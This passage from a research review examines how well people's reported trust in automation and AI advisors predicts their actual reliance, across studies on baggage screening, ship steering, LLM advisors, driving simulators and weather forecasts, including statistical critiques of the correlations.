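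At the end, the students answered five questions about the aid. The correlation between trust and following its advice was 0.45 in the first experiment (20% of the variance). In the second, it was 0.59 (35%) among students who saw Caskade's confidence and 0.67 (45%) among those who did not.

The correlations are high by the standards of this research, although Pharmer and colleagues call them relatively low because they leave most of the variance unexplained. With a correlation of 0.67, someone with above-average trust has about a 73% chance of also following the advice more than average.

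There are several reasons not to expect correlations this high elsewhere. One of the five questions was "Did you follow the advice given by the automation?" The article does not specify whether its trust score was the single question about trust or a combination of all five. If it was a combination, the score included people's own reports of the behavior it was supposed to predict.

The number of people behind the correlations is also uncertain. The first experiment had 72 students, and the article reports a correlation of 0.36 between trust and total score as not significant. With 72 people, that correlation would be clearly significant. It would not be significant only if the sample were about 30 or fewer, which suggests that many students' ratings are missing from the analysis. In the second experiment, 56 people took part, but the test comparing trust between the two groups implies a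 sample of 42. With 30 people, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.7.

The first experiment is not new evidence either, because Pharmer and colleagues had already published it in shorter form in 2021, and its correlation of 0.45 is one of the 25 in Patton's table.

The students rated their trust after 40 rounds of feedback. In the first experiment, those who followed Caskade more earned higher total scores (r = 0.62), so their success may have raised their trust ratings.

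### Low correlations among professionals

Studies of people who do such work professionally have mostly found correlations near zero. Huegli and colleagues had 100 airport screeners search 384 X-ray images for guns, knives and bombs hidden in electronic devices. Two of the three groups worked with an explosives detector that drew a red frame around suspicious objects. It flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms.

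Screeners often overruled the detector. When it correctly flagged a bomb, they acted on the alarm 58% of the time if the bomb was in a separate tray and 46% of the time if it was inside a bag.

Afterwards, 59 of the screeners who had used the detector filled in the 12-item trust questionnaire. Their scores correlated at −0.11 with acting on alarms and at 0.14 with clearing images that had raised no alarm. Neither correlation was statistically significant. With 59 people, a correlation of −0.11 is compatible with true values from about −0.36 to 0.15, so a moderate positive link between trust and acting on alarms is unlikely.

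An earlier experiment by Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared how certified screeners and inexperienced students looked for guns and knives. Half of each group had an aid that they could turn off. It never missed a weapon but sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong object.

Among the 15 students who had the aid, trust correlated at 0.56 with acting on its alarms and at 0.00 with accepting its all-clear. Among 12 screeners, the correlations were −0.06 and 0.01. The researchers excluded three more screeners who had mostly worked with the aid turned off. Those three might have been the least trusting, so excluding them could have hidden a link by narrowing the range of trust scores.

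The screeners acted on 76% of the aid's alarms on average, compared with 58% for the students, although the screeners' trust ratings were not significantly higher. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the students used the aid as a guide, while the screeners used it to confirm what they had already seen. If so, a screener's agreement with the aid would depend mostly on the image and little on trust.

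The idea is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. With groups this small, the difference between 0.56 and −0.06 is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12). The study by Huegli and colleagues gives the idea some support because it found similarly low correlations in a larger group of professionals.

The 17 Army aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues were also professionals, with more than 2,000 flight hours on average. None of the tests of their trust scores against their use of the automation was close to significant. The lowest p-value was 0.386, for the relationship between trust in this system and accepting prompts to switch it on. But with only 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the study by Huegli and colleagues is better evidence that professionals' trust scores can be nearly unrelated to their behavior.

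### Recent studies of AI advice

Most of the correlations so far concern alarms and older kinds of automation. An exception is the 0.425 from the AI fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same figures to three decimal places but calls the score "subjective reliance" instead of trust, and the questionnaire a "trust and belief intention scale".

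The change of name affects what the correlation means. If some of the questions ask whether people intend to believe the AI, the score partly measures intention, which should predict the matching behavior better than trust does. The negative correlations within the experiment's separate conditions are another reason not to rely on the pooled figure.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* used accuracy instead of reliance as the outcome in a face-matching task. Participants worked with a simulated face recognition system that was right 95% of the time. Each person's trust in the system minus their self-confidence correlated at 0.32 with how much the system improved their accuracy.

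This is almost the same as the 0.31 and 0.32 that Patton found between trust minus self-confidence and switching on an aid. Accuracy is only an indirect sign of reliance, but people who often overrule such an accurate system usually gain less from it.

### What separates high correlations from low ones

The ship-steering and baggage-screening studies differ in several ways that could explain their results. The group sizes for the ship-steering study are estimates inferred from its statistical tests.

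| Study and group | People | Behavior | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment | about 30 students | following steering advice | 0.45 |
| Second experiment, confidence shown | about 20 students | following steering advice | 0.59 |
| Second experiment, confidence hidden | about 20 students | following steering advice | 0.67 |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues, students | 15 | acting on alarms | 0.56 |
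| | | accepting the all-clear | 0.00 |
| Same study, screeners | 12 | acting on alarms | −0.06 |
| | | accepting the all-clear | 0.01 |
| Huegli and colleagues, screeners | 59 | acting on alarms | −0.11 |
| | | accepting silence | 0.14 |

All these studies measured trust at the end of the session, so timing alone can't explain why some correlations are high and others are near zero. Feedback might explain part of the difference. The students steering ships saw a score after every maneuver, which could have affected both their trust and their willingness to follow the aid. The screeners in the larger study got no feedback during the main test. But the students searching for guns and knives seem to have had none either, and their trust still correlated with acting on alarms.

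In the ship study, Pharmer and colleagues asked whether people trusted the system "to give accurate advice", which is close to the behavior they recorded. Both baggage studies used the more general 12-item scale. This difference in wording may help explain the higher correlations in the ship study, but it can't explain the difference between students and screeners in the 2019 experiment, because both groups filled in the same questionnaire.

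Questions about people's general tendency to trust have been especially poor predictors of reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason cite two earlier studies in which this tendency did not predict reliance on AI, and it did not predict the aviators' use of automation either.

Too few trials can't be the main reason Huegli and colleagues found almost no link between screeners' reported trust and whether they followed the advice. More choices should reduce noise, and each screener saw 384 images, although only 46 had an alarm. Pharmer and colleagues found a strong link with 40 scenarios. The screeners also varied little in how they handled images without an alarm. When those images had no bomb either, screeners cleared 91% on average in one condition and 97% in the other.

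**Type of behavior.** Without the four subset correlations, the average correlations in Patton's table are nearly the same for compliance (0.19) and reliance (0.22). The average for turning automation on is 0.07, but it comes from only six correlations, five of them from samples of 6 or 18 people.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative because the same people supply both correlations, but they show no consistent pattern so far. Davenport and Bustamante (2010) found that reported trust correlated at −0.06 with compliance and 0.17 with reliance among 100 people. Huegli and colleagues also found a higher correlation for reliance. Among the students in the 2019 baggage experiment, the correlation was much higher for compliance.

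The degree of automation may matter more. It is lower when an aid only diagnoses a situation and higher when it also recommends an action. In Patton's table, the two largest entries from Chien and colleagues, each listing 360 people, show a correlation between trust and compliance of 0.30 with a lower degree of automation and 0.09 with a higher one. If this result holds up, trust scores may predict compliance less well for AI systems that recommend actions than for those that only supply information. The ship-steering aid is a counterexample, though, because it recommended actions and produced some of the highest correlations.

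The high correlations between reported trust and following advice came from students, and most of those near zero came from professionals. In the 2019 experiment, however, students' trust did not predict whether they accepted the all-clear.

Expertise may also lower the correlation because of how researchers measure behavior. In the baggage studies, a screener who spots a gun without help and then marks the bag as unsafe counts as complying with the aid. Recording the switch rate instead would remove these cases. If professionals' trust still didn't predict how often they switched, that would be much stronger evidence that trust matters less to experts.

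### Preferring an advisor and using its advice

Some researchers ask people which kind of advisor they prefer instead of how much they trust one. People often prefer algorithms for questions that seem objective or numerical and humans for more subjective ones. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found in two studies, reported in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, that such preferences did not predict whether or how people used the advice.

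*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) reports a similar result from three forecasting studies in which the advice came from a human expert, an algorithm or a combination of the two. People chose the combination when asked which they preferred, but when they were simply given advice, they changed their forecasts by similar amounts whatever its source. They revised only about half of their forecasts, although following the advice would have made the forecasts more accurate on average.

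A preference is weaker evidence of how someone will behave than a trust score because it only ranks the options. Someone who would rate an algorithm at 9 and a human expert at 8 prefers the algorithm, and so does someone who would rate them at 3 and 2. But the first person may take advice from either, while the second may ignore both.

Seeing the advice can also make its source less important. Before the advice appears, people know little about it except who or what will provide it. Once they see a forecast of 70%, they can compare it with their own estimate and decide whether it seems reasonable. Stated preferences might therefore predict behavior better when people must choose an advisor before seeing any advice, because that choice matches the question they answered.

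## Experiments that change the AI and compare trust with reliance

Researchers can change the system, for example by making its advice worse, and see whether average trust and average reliance both fall. The two averages can move together even when trust and reliance are only weakly correlated across users of the same system.

Suppose 100 people use an assistant that is right 70% of the time, and another 100 use one that is right 95% of the time. If the more accurate assistant raised both trust scores and reliance by 0.8 standard deviations, but the two were unrelated within each group, their correlation across all 200 people would be only 0.14.

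Conversely, a friendlier interface might raise everyone's trust rating by a point without changing anyone's behavior. The people with the highest ratings could still be the ones who use the AI most.

If researchers randomly assign people to the two systems, they can conclude that the system caused any difference in trust or reliance, but not that trust caused the difference in reliance. A better system may give better arguments, which may persuade people regardless of how much they trust it.

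Measurement noise makes it harder to compare the effects on trust and reliance, because it shrinks effects measured in standard deviations just as it shrinks correlations. If an improvement to the AI truly raises both trust and reliance by 0.8 standard deviations, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.90 would show a rise of 0.76, while a behavioral measure with a reliability of 0.50 would show a rise of 0.57. Noisier records of behavior could therefore explain part of why Patton and Wickens found that better automation raises trust about twice as fast as dependence.

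### Advisors with good and bad track records

Jones and colleagues compared ratings with reliance in four experiments on conversational advice. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and the students got only 49% right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, and answered them again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation, the student learned the correct answer.

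The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. A helpful advisor argued for the correct answer every time, a mixed advisor did so twice, and an unhelpful advisor never did. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time, regardless of its track record.

In that final conversation, 95% of students with a helpful advisor adopted its answer, as did 80% with a mixed advisor and 61% with an unhelpful one. Four errors in a row therefore reduced reliance, but most students still adopted the advisor's answer.

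In the exit survey, the students rated how likely they would be to follow the advisor's recommendations if they needed advice in a real situation. This was the closest question to one about trust, since none of the questions used that word. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.1 for the helpful advisor, 3.9 for the mixed one and 2.5 for the unhelpful one.

Despite the rating of 2.5, the students followed the advice 61% of the time, partly because they had been very unsure about the final question, with an average confidence of 21%. Jones and colleagues estimate that students this unsure would change their answers about 40% of the time by chance. Someone who doubts both the advisor and their own answer has little reason to keep that answer, as Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence would suggest.

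The students' earlier behavior supports this explanation. They felt confident about the first four questions. When the unhelpful advisor disagreed with them on these, they followed it 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The rate rose to 61% only when they reached a question they were unsure of. They also had nobody else to ask and earned nothing for a correct answer, whereas the survey question was about a real situation.

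The 61% is also imprecise, because it represents about 22 of 36 people. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

### Why the abstract gives 21%

In their abstract, Jones and colleagues say that people who received feedback followed unhelpful models 21% of the time. This figure comes from the third experiment, in which 420 students either received feedback or did not. Some talked with the advisor, while others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the advisor always argued for the wrong answer.

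Among students who had conversations and received feedback, the helpful advisor talked 67% of them out of their correct answers, and the unhelpful advisor 21%. Students this confident would change their answers by chance about 3% of the time. The unhelpful advisor's rate was therefore about 18 percentage points above chance, compared with about 21 in the first experiment. Most of the difference between 61% and 21% comes from how confident the students initially were.

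The second experiment repeated the first without feedback. The fourth gave feedback to 263 adults, whose advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. The table shows how often people followed the advisor on the final question. "Willingness" is their rating, from 1 to 7, of how likely they would be to follow the advisor in a real situation.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Initial confidence | Followed | Willingness |
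|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | yes | 21% | helpful 95%, mixed 80%, unhelpful 61% | 4.1, 3.9, 2.5 |
| 2, AI | no | 23% | helpful 90%, mixed 88%, unhelpful 89% | 4.5, 3.9, 3.9 |
| 3, AI in conversation | yes | 95% | helpful 67%, unhelpful 21% | higher for helpful |
| 3, AI in conversation | no | 95% | helpful 38%, unhelpful 48% | no clear difference |
| 4, AI | yes | 90% | helpful 90%, mixed 55% | 5.4, 4.0 |
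| 4, human | yes | 90% | helpful 51%, mixed 45% | 4.3, 3.8 |

Without feedback, the advisor's record did not clearly affect whether people followed its advice. The difference between 38% and 48% in the third experiment was not statistically significant.

### Noticing errors without relying less

Jones and colleagues conclude that, when ratings and behavior differed, the ratings were usually more sensitive to the quality of the advice. In the second experiment, for example, students rated the helpful advisor 3.0 out of 7 for how often it had been wrong and the unhelpful one 4.0, yet they followed both equally often. In the third, students who received no feedback thought the unhelpful advisor was less persuasive and more likely to be deceiving them, but they didn't follow it any less.

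The fourth experiment found the same pattern with human advisors. People rated the frequency of errors at 2.8 for helpful advisors and 4.0 for mixed ones, but the advisor's record had no clear effect on how often people followed the advice.

Ratings of willingness to follow the advisor match behavior much more closely than these ratings of what the advisor said. In every experiment with feedback, people were clearly more willing to follow the best AI advisor than the worst, and they did follow it more. Without feedback, or with human advisors, neither willingness nor behavior differed clearly between the best and worst advisors. People can apparently notice an advisor's mistakes without becoming less willing to use it.

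This matters for trust scales that mix statements about the system with statements about the person's confidence in it. If people notice more errors but remain equally willing to follow the advice, their total scores could fall while their reliance stays the same.

Behavior also depended partly on the advisor's quality in the second experiment. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first four conversations, students followed the helpful advisor 83% of the time and the unhelpful one 53%. They resisted many false claims on questions they felt confident about, then gave in on the final question, which they knew little about. Their estimates of the advisor's errors may simply reflect the earlier disagreements.

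In the third experiment, students relied on the AI more after a conversation than after a one-line hint, even though they thought the conversational advisor was more likely to have made mistakes. They followed the AI on 42% of final questions after a conversation, but on only 17% after a hint. They also found the conversational advisor more persuasive and likeable.

### Risk and failures in a self-driving car

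In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) changed the driving conditions in a simulator and found that trust and reliance shifted together. The simulated car kept its lane and speed on a highway, and the 40 drivers could watch YouTube during the drive. They remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time.

The first drive took place in sunshine. The second took place in heavy rain, and the car drifted slightly toward the lane marking four times. The researchers told the drivers that half their payment depended on how well the second drive went, although everyone received the full amount.

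| Measure | Low risk | High risk | Size of change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.13 |
| Time looking at the tablet, not the road | 42% | 27% | 0.72 |

All three measures changed in the direction one would expect, and trust changed most. The trust figure averages eight ratings per drive, so it should be less noisy than a single rating.

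Every driver completed the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this should have worked against their result, because trust usually grows with practice. A bigger problem is that the weather, the car's steering and the payment all changed at once. A driver with money at stake might take the wheel without trusting the car any less.

In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Half of the drivers experienced this early in the drive and half experienced it late. Trust ratings fell by about 31% after an early failure and about 35% after a late one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

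Ebinger and colleagues then followed the 20 drivers in the early-failure group. The drivers' trust fell after the first failure and recovered gradually once the second was over. They also watched the road more after the failure, but soon returned to the video. Ebinger and colleagues leave open whether trust really recovers more slowly than monitoring, because they measured trust at set moments but averaged eye movements over whole minutes, which makes the timing of the two hard to compare.

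The analysis compares only averages, so it doesn't show whether the drivers who lost the most trust also took over most often.

### Explanations that raise trust

An explanation can change what people think of a system without changing how often it is right. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) report a ship-search experiment with 126 participants. Each participant steered a ship around a screen and tried to work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect and was right 87% of the time. Half of the participants received a one-sentence explanation, for example that ship 2 had been shadowing their ship for 13 of the last 15 moves.

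People who saw explanations rated their trust in the aid at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for those who did not, a statistically significant difference. They agreed with the aid on 88% of trials, compared with 86%, and when the aid was wrong, they agreed with it 74% of the time, compared with 68%. Neither difference in agreement was significant.

Patton and colleagues conclude that explanations raised trust but not compliance. Their data are compatible with no effect on compliance, but also with equal effects on trust and compliance. The effect was 0.37 standard deviations for trust and 0.18 for compliance, and with this many people each figure could be off by about 0.35 in either direction. Compliance also had little room to rise, since people already agreed with the aid about as often as it was right.

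Two experiments on snowfall forecasts provide better evidence that explanations can affect trust and reliance differently. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, asked students to decide whether a school should close the next day. The school was supposed to close if at least 6 inches of snow fell. The forecasts pointed to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others. In one set of ten forecasts, each student saw only the predicted snowfall. In another, they also saw raw data such as temperature, humidity and wind direction.

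The analysis covered 202 students in the first experiment and 161 in the second. In the first, the raw data always matched the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. In the second, the data matched the snow that actually fell, so a student who read the data carefully could sometimes spot a bad forecast.

In the first experiment, seeing the raw data raised students' trust in each forecast as they read it, by about 0.4 points on a 6-point scale. It did not clearly change the overall trust they reported after ten forecasts, or how often they followed the forecasts.

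In the second experiment, adding the raw data raised overall trust by 0.45 points among students given forecasts that were 70% accurate, but reduced their odds of following the forecast by about 40%. Adding the data barely changed overall trust among students given forecasts that were 90% accurate.

Short suggests that these students trusted the raw data more and the prediction less. That may have been sensible, since a person can reasonably think better of a forecaster who shows the evidence, then use that evidence to overrule the forecast. But the raw data didn't make the students' decisions more accurate, and several said the symbols were confusing.

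Raising the accuracy of the forecasts increased both overall trust and reliance. Reliance could not rise much, because students already followed the 70% accurate forecasts about 82% to 85% of the time. They followed the 90% accurate ones about 90% of the time.

Short also concludes that accuracy and raw data affected trust more than reliance, as Patton and Wickens would predict. This conclusion rests on shares of variance that include lasting differences between students, such as a general tendency to give high ratings. Without those differences, the gap between trust and reliance is quite small. Accuracy and raw data together account for 6% of the variance in overall trust and 4% of the variance in following in the first experiment, and for 12% and 9% in the second.

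The predicted amount of snow affected reliance far more than trust. Students were more likely to follow a forecast the further it was from the 6-inch limit. This distance alone accounted for 31% of the variance in whether they followed it in the first experiment and 42% in the second, but only 1% to 2% of the variance in trust in the forecast. If a forecast is for 9 inches, it can be wrong by 2 inches and the school should still close. A student who trusts two forecasts equally may therefore have good reason to follow one and question the other.

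### The "trust reliance paradox"

In *Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox?*, Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues (2021) named the gap between what people report and what they do. In their experiment, as described by Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*), 156 participants answered multiple-choice comprehension questions with help from a conversational bot. They trusted incorrect advice less, but still changed their answers to match it.

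Someone's trust can fall from 6 to 4 on a 7-point scale and still be high enough for them to accept many suggestions, so this need not be a paradox. To show that trust and reliance had diverged, a study would need to find that reliance stayed the same or rose as trust fell.

In another part of the experiment, trust and reliance moved together. Schmitt and colleagues report that showing some participants how accurate the bot was increased both trust and reliance when its advice was wrong, and decreased both when its advice was right. Both changes were in the wrong direction, so agreement between trust and reliance doesn't show that people should follow the advice.

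### Changing only the label

When researchers make an AI more accurate, they also change the advice that people receive. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, avoided this by changing only the advice's stated source. Physicians looked at chest X-rays, read diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong, rated its quality and made a diagnosis. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI.

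Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly worse regardless of its label. Rating AI advice lower apparently did not protect the radiologists from its errors.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence of a gap between opinion and behavior, because diagnostic accuracy doesn't directly measure reliance, and the physicians rated the quality of particular pieces of advice rather than their trust in an AI system.

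In a follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice labeled as AI higher than advice labeled as human. This change in ratings from the earlier study suggests that physicians' opinions of AI advice are not fixed. Physicians made the most accurate diagnoses when the advice was labeled as AI and came with markings on the X-ray. But the follow-up used only correct advice, so it can't show whether a low opinion of AI advice protects people from its errors.

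### When trust and reliance respond alike

Across these experiments, trust and reliance usually change together when the system's performance changes and people can see the results. They are more likely to diverge when the change affects how the advice looks, who seems to have written it, or what else people can see. Holland and colleagues' experiment is an exception, because participants' switching followed the aid's accuracy but their trust ratings did not.

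In most of the apparent gaps between trust and reliance, one effect is statistically significant and the other is not, which is weak evidence that the two effects differ. Short's second experiment is more convincing because trust and reliance both changed significantly, in opposite directions.

| Study | What changed | Effect on trust or related ratings | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, AI with feedback | better track record | willingness to follow rose | rose |
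| Same study, AI without feedback | better track record | willingness did not clearly change; some other ratings improved | no clear change |
| Same study, human advisors with feedback | better track record | willingness did not clearly change; people noticed fewer errors | no clear change |
| Ebinger and colleagues | higher risk | fell | fell |
| Same study | temporary failures | fell, then recovered gradually | fell, then recovered quickly |
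| Short, both experiments | more accurate forecasts | rose | rose |
| Same study, first experiment | raw data that matched the forecast | rose for each forecast, but not overall | no clear change |
| Same study, second experiment | raw data that could reveal errors | rose | fell |
| Patton and colleagues | explanations | rose | no clear change |
| Schmitt and colleagues | display of the bot's accuracy | rose for wrong advice, fell for correct advice | rose for wrong advice, fell for correct advice |
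| Gaube and colleagues | AI label instead of human label | radiologists rated the advice lower | wrong advice did harm under either label |

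## Whether ratings lead or lag behavior over repeated use

A better AI can raise both trust and reliance, but comparing averages doesn't show which changes first. The order matters to a company that wants to use trust ratings as an early warning. The company has time to respond if users' ratings fall before they abandon a product, but if ratings fall only afterwards, it would have seen the problem sooner in its usage records.

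To learn whether trust ratings change before or after behavior does, researchers ask people for a rating after every decision, or every few decisions, and compare each rating with the choices before and after it.

### Three explanations for one pattern

Suppose Maria uses an AI to check invoices and usually rates her trust in it at 7 out of 10. On Monday it misses an obvious mistake, and she lowers her rating to 4. On Tuesday she ignores its advice. There are at least three possible explanations:

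- Maria ignored the advice because she trusted the AI less.
- She had already been ignoring its advice for a week, and her rating caught up with her behavior.
- The missed mistake lowered her rating and also made her ignore the advice, but neither change affected the other.

All three could produce a correlation between today's rating and tomorrow's choice. To separate them, an analyst can use a lagged model, which predicts each choice from what happened before it. A simple version is:

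next choice = person's usual tendency + a × (latest rating − person's average rating) + b × last choice + c × last result

The last result is whether the AI was right. If trust shapes the next choice, *a* should stay above zero when the model includes the other terms. If *a* is positive without those terms but falls to zero once the last result is added, the third explanation fits better. The second explanation can be tested with a reverse model that predicts the next rating from the last choice, the last rating and the last result. Both models could show an effect, as Lee and See's feedback loop implies.

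Subtracting each person's average rating to remove lasting differences between people can introduce error, because the average includes ratings made after the choice, which the choice may have influenced. This error is usually small over 30 decisions but can be serious over five. Something the model leaves out, such as fatigue, could also change both trust and behavior.

In the main model in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, a study of financial advice, trust predicted reliance with a standardized coefficient of 0.594. When the analysis separated each participant's average trust from the changes around that average, the coefficient for the changes was 0.533, so lasting differences between people can't explain the whole link. But the model uses trust and reliance measured at the same moment, so it can't show which came first. The reliance measure may also be a rating rather than a record of behavior.

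### A rating before each decision

Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, in which people rated their trust between problems, had two groups of 30 laypeople and one of 20 doctors. The simulated AI displayed its confidence in every answer. For the doctors and one lay group, the displayed confidence matched the AI's accuracy, which was 71% overall. For the other lay group, the AI was overconfident and 64% accurate.

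The analysis leaves out each person's first problem, which had no earlier rating, and every problem on which the person's first answer matched the AI's. For the remaining decisions, Srinivasan and Thomason correlated trust levels with people's average behavior at each level, giving more weight to levels with more decisions. The ranges below cover the three groups.

| Behavior on the next problem | Correlation with trust level |
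|---|---|
| Switch rate | 0.796 to 0.949 |
| Over-reliance | 0.500 to 0.780 |
| Under-reliance | −0.903 to −0.742 |

Over-reliance here is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to. Under-reliance is the share of its correct answers that they did not switch to. Both measure switching, so the three rows largely show the same thing, that people switched more often when their last rating was higher, whether the AI was right or wrong.

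The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason describe very high and very low trust as a cognitive bias. But high trust also led people to accept more correct answers, so its overall effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right.

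Repeatedly asking people about trust could have created the link if they had tried to act consistently with their last answer. To test this, Srinivasan and Thomason compared people who rated their trust with people who did not. Their switch rates were almost the same, at 48.6% and 49.9%.

### From trust levels to single decisions

Averaging makes these correlations much higher than the correlation between a rating and a single decision. The size of the difference depends on how steeply switching rises with trust.

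Suppose ratings are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the chance of switching rises steadily from 25% at a rating of 0 to 75% at a rating of 10. The ratings then correlate with the eleven switch rates at 1.0, but with single decisions at only about 0.32. A yes-or-no outcome with an average rate of p has a variance of p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for the average switch rate of 50%. The variance of the eleven switch rates is only 0.025, so the ratings explain 0.025 ÷ 0.25, or 10%, of the variance in single decisions. The correlation is the square root of that share.

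Predicting "switch" for each decision with a rating above 5 and "no switch" for each one below 5 would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The doctors' results give a rough estimate from real data. With acceptance rates of 26% and 8%, the correlation between being in the high-trust group and accepting a given wrong diagnosis can't exceed about 0.25. For rejecting a correct diagnosis, the limit is about 0.28. Trust group would therefore explain at most about 6% of the variance in the first decision and 8% in the second. The full ratings might explain somewhat more, because dividing them into two groups discards information.

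The percentages are also uncertain because they are based on small counts. If the doctors' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the 20 doctors would have disagreed with about 150 of the AI's wrong diagnoses and 110 of its correct ones. Dividing these cases by trust level makes the counts smaller still.

Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions because some people had very few relevant ones, but pooling mixes differences between people with changes within each person. Judging by the accuracy figures, a typical participant disagreed with the AI on only 12 or 13 of the 30 problems, too few to estimate a separate switch rate at each trust level. A lagged model can use everyone's decisions at once and still remove each person's average, so it wouldn't need those separate rates.

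### How far the AI's recent record explains trust

The participants learned the correct answer just before each rating, so the last result could have affected both the rating and the next choice. Another part of Srinivasan and Thomason's study gives an idea of how strongly trust followed such results. They wanted to know whether an AI could estimate someone's trust without asking, and they tried five methods. One of them keeps a running score:

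new score = w × latest result + (1 − w) × previous score

The latest result is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and *w* is its weight in the new score. If *w* is 0.3 and the score is 0.5, one error lowers the score to 0.05. Two correct answers then raise it to 0.53.

In 30 new sessions, this score correlated with people's actual trust ratings at 0.43. Across the five methods, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. None of the methods reliably detected moments of very high or very low trust. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, were 0.5 or lower. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the alarms are false and half the real cases are missed.

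The attempt did not produce a replacement for asking people about their trust. But a correlation of 0.43 means that a simple record of the AI's right and wrong answers accounts for about 19% of the variance in trust ratings, so recent results could plausibly be a common cause of trust and reliance. Most of the variance remains unexplained, and some of it may come from lasting differences between people. Four of the five methods ignore whether the person followed the advice, so the test provides little evidence about how well people's choices reflect their trust.

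The ratings themselves were more useful. In one experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model. For half of them, the AI added an argument for its answer when their last trust rating was below 5, and an argument against it, if it had one, when their rating was above 8. When trust was low, this group rejected 44% of correct answers, compared with 65% in the other group. When it was high, they accepted 42% of wrong answers, compared with 56%.

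A rating can help an AI decide when to add an argument, even if it predicts single decisions poorly, because an unnecessary argument does little harm. The result doesn't show that trust caused the errors, since arguments might help at any level of trust. In another experiment, though, supporting arguments generally helped less when people saw them on every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw the arguments saw more misleading ones and stopped believing them.

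### Ratings that rarely change

A rating that stays the same can't give early warning of a change in behavior. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed data from 240 people who each worked with an AI on 30 problems involving grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each problem, people chose whether to use the AI and learned whether it was right. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. This estimate measures expected accuracy, which is only one part of trust.

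People left their estimate unchanged after 67% of the problems. They were more likely to change it when the result surprised them, and slightly more likely in the first three problems of each task than later.

Small changes would often have been reasonable. Biswas and colleagues compare people's estimates with a standard rule for learning from evidence:

new estimate = (S × starting estimate + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

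The starting estimate carries the same weight as *S* past observations. If someone starts at 70% and *S* is 10, one error should lower the estimate to 64%, and one success should raise it to 73%. A person might reasonably leave a slider where it is when the change is only three points.

When people changed their estimates, the changes were about as large as the rule implies. A slope of 1 would mean a perfect match on average. The slope was 0.95 for the estimates that changed and 0.49 when the analysis also included those that didn't. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people learn almost perfectly, because the higher figure excludes every case in which people left their estimates unchanged.

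A person's rating may stay the same because their opinion changed too little to report, or because they learned nothing. Some people never changed their estimate in all 30 problems. Their estimates were off by about 30 points on average at both the start and end of a task, while everyone else's average error fell from about 30 points to 21.

Biswas and colleagues did not test whether changes in people's estimates came before changes in their use of the AI. People were about equally likely to change their estimates after using the AI (30%) and after declining to use it (33%).

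### When behavior changes and trust does not

Holland and colleagues' experiment with blue and orange squares is the clearest case of behavior changing while trust ratings stayed flat. Over the whole experiment, the switch rate rose by about 10 percentage points in the group whose aid improved and fell by about 15 in the group whose aid got worse.

People may have felt less sure of their wrong answers, and a rough calculation shows that this could be enough to explain the results without trust lagging behind reliance. Suppose someone gets 70% of the images right alone, and switches in 40% of disagreements when their first answer was wrong and in 25% when it was right.

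If the aid is right half the time, the person's first answer is wrong in 30% of disagreements, and they switch in about 30% of all disagreements. If the aid is always right, their first answer is wrong in every disagreement, and they switch in 40%. The switch rate therefore rises by about 10 points, close to the rise in the experiment, with no change in trust. In that case, the ratings did not lag behind behavior. People had no information that would change their ratings, because nobody told them which answers were correct.

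Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues earlier used a similar task in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* and found that early failures can keep trust low. When the aid's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, trust started high and declined, but trust also declined when accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, accuracy rose from 70% to 100%, and trust rose.

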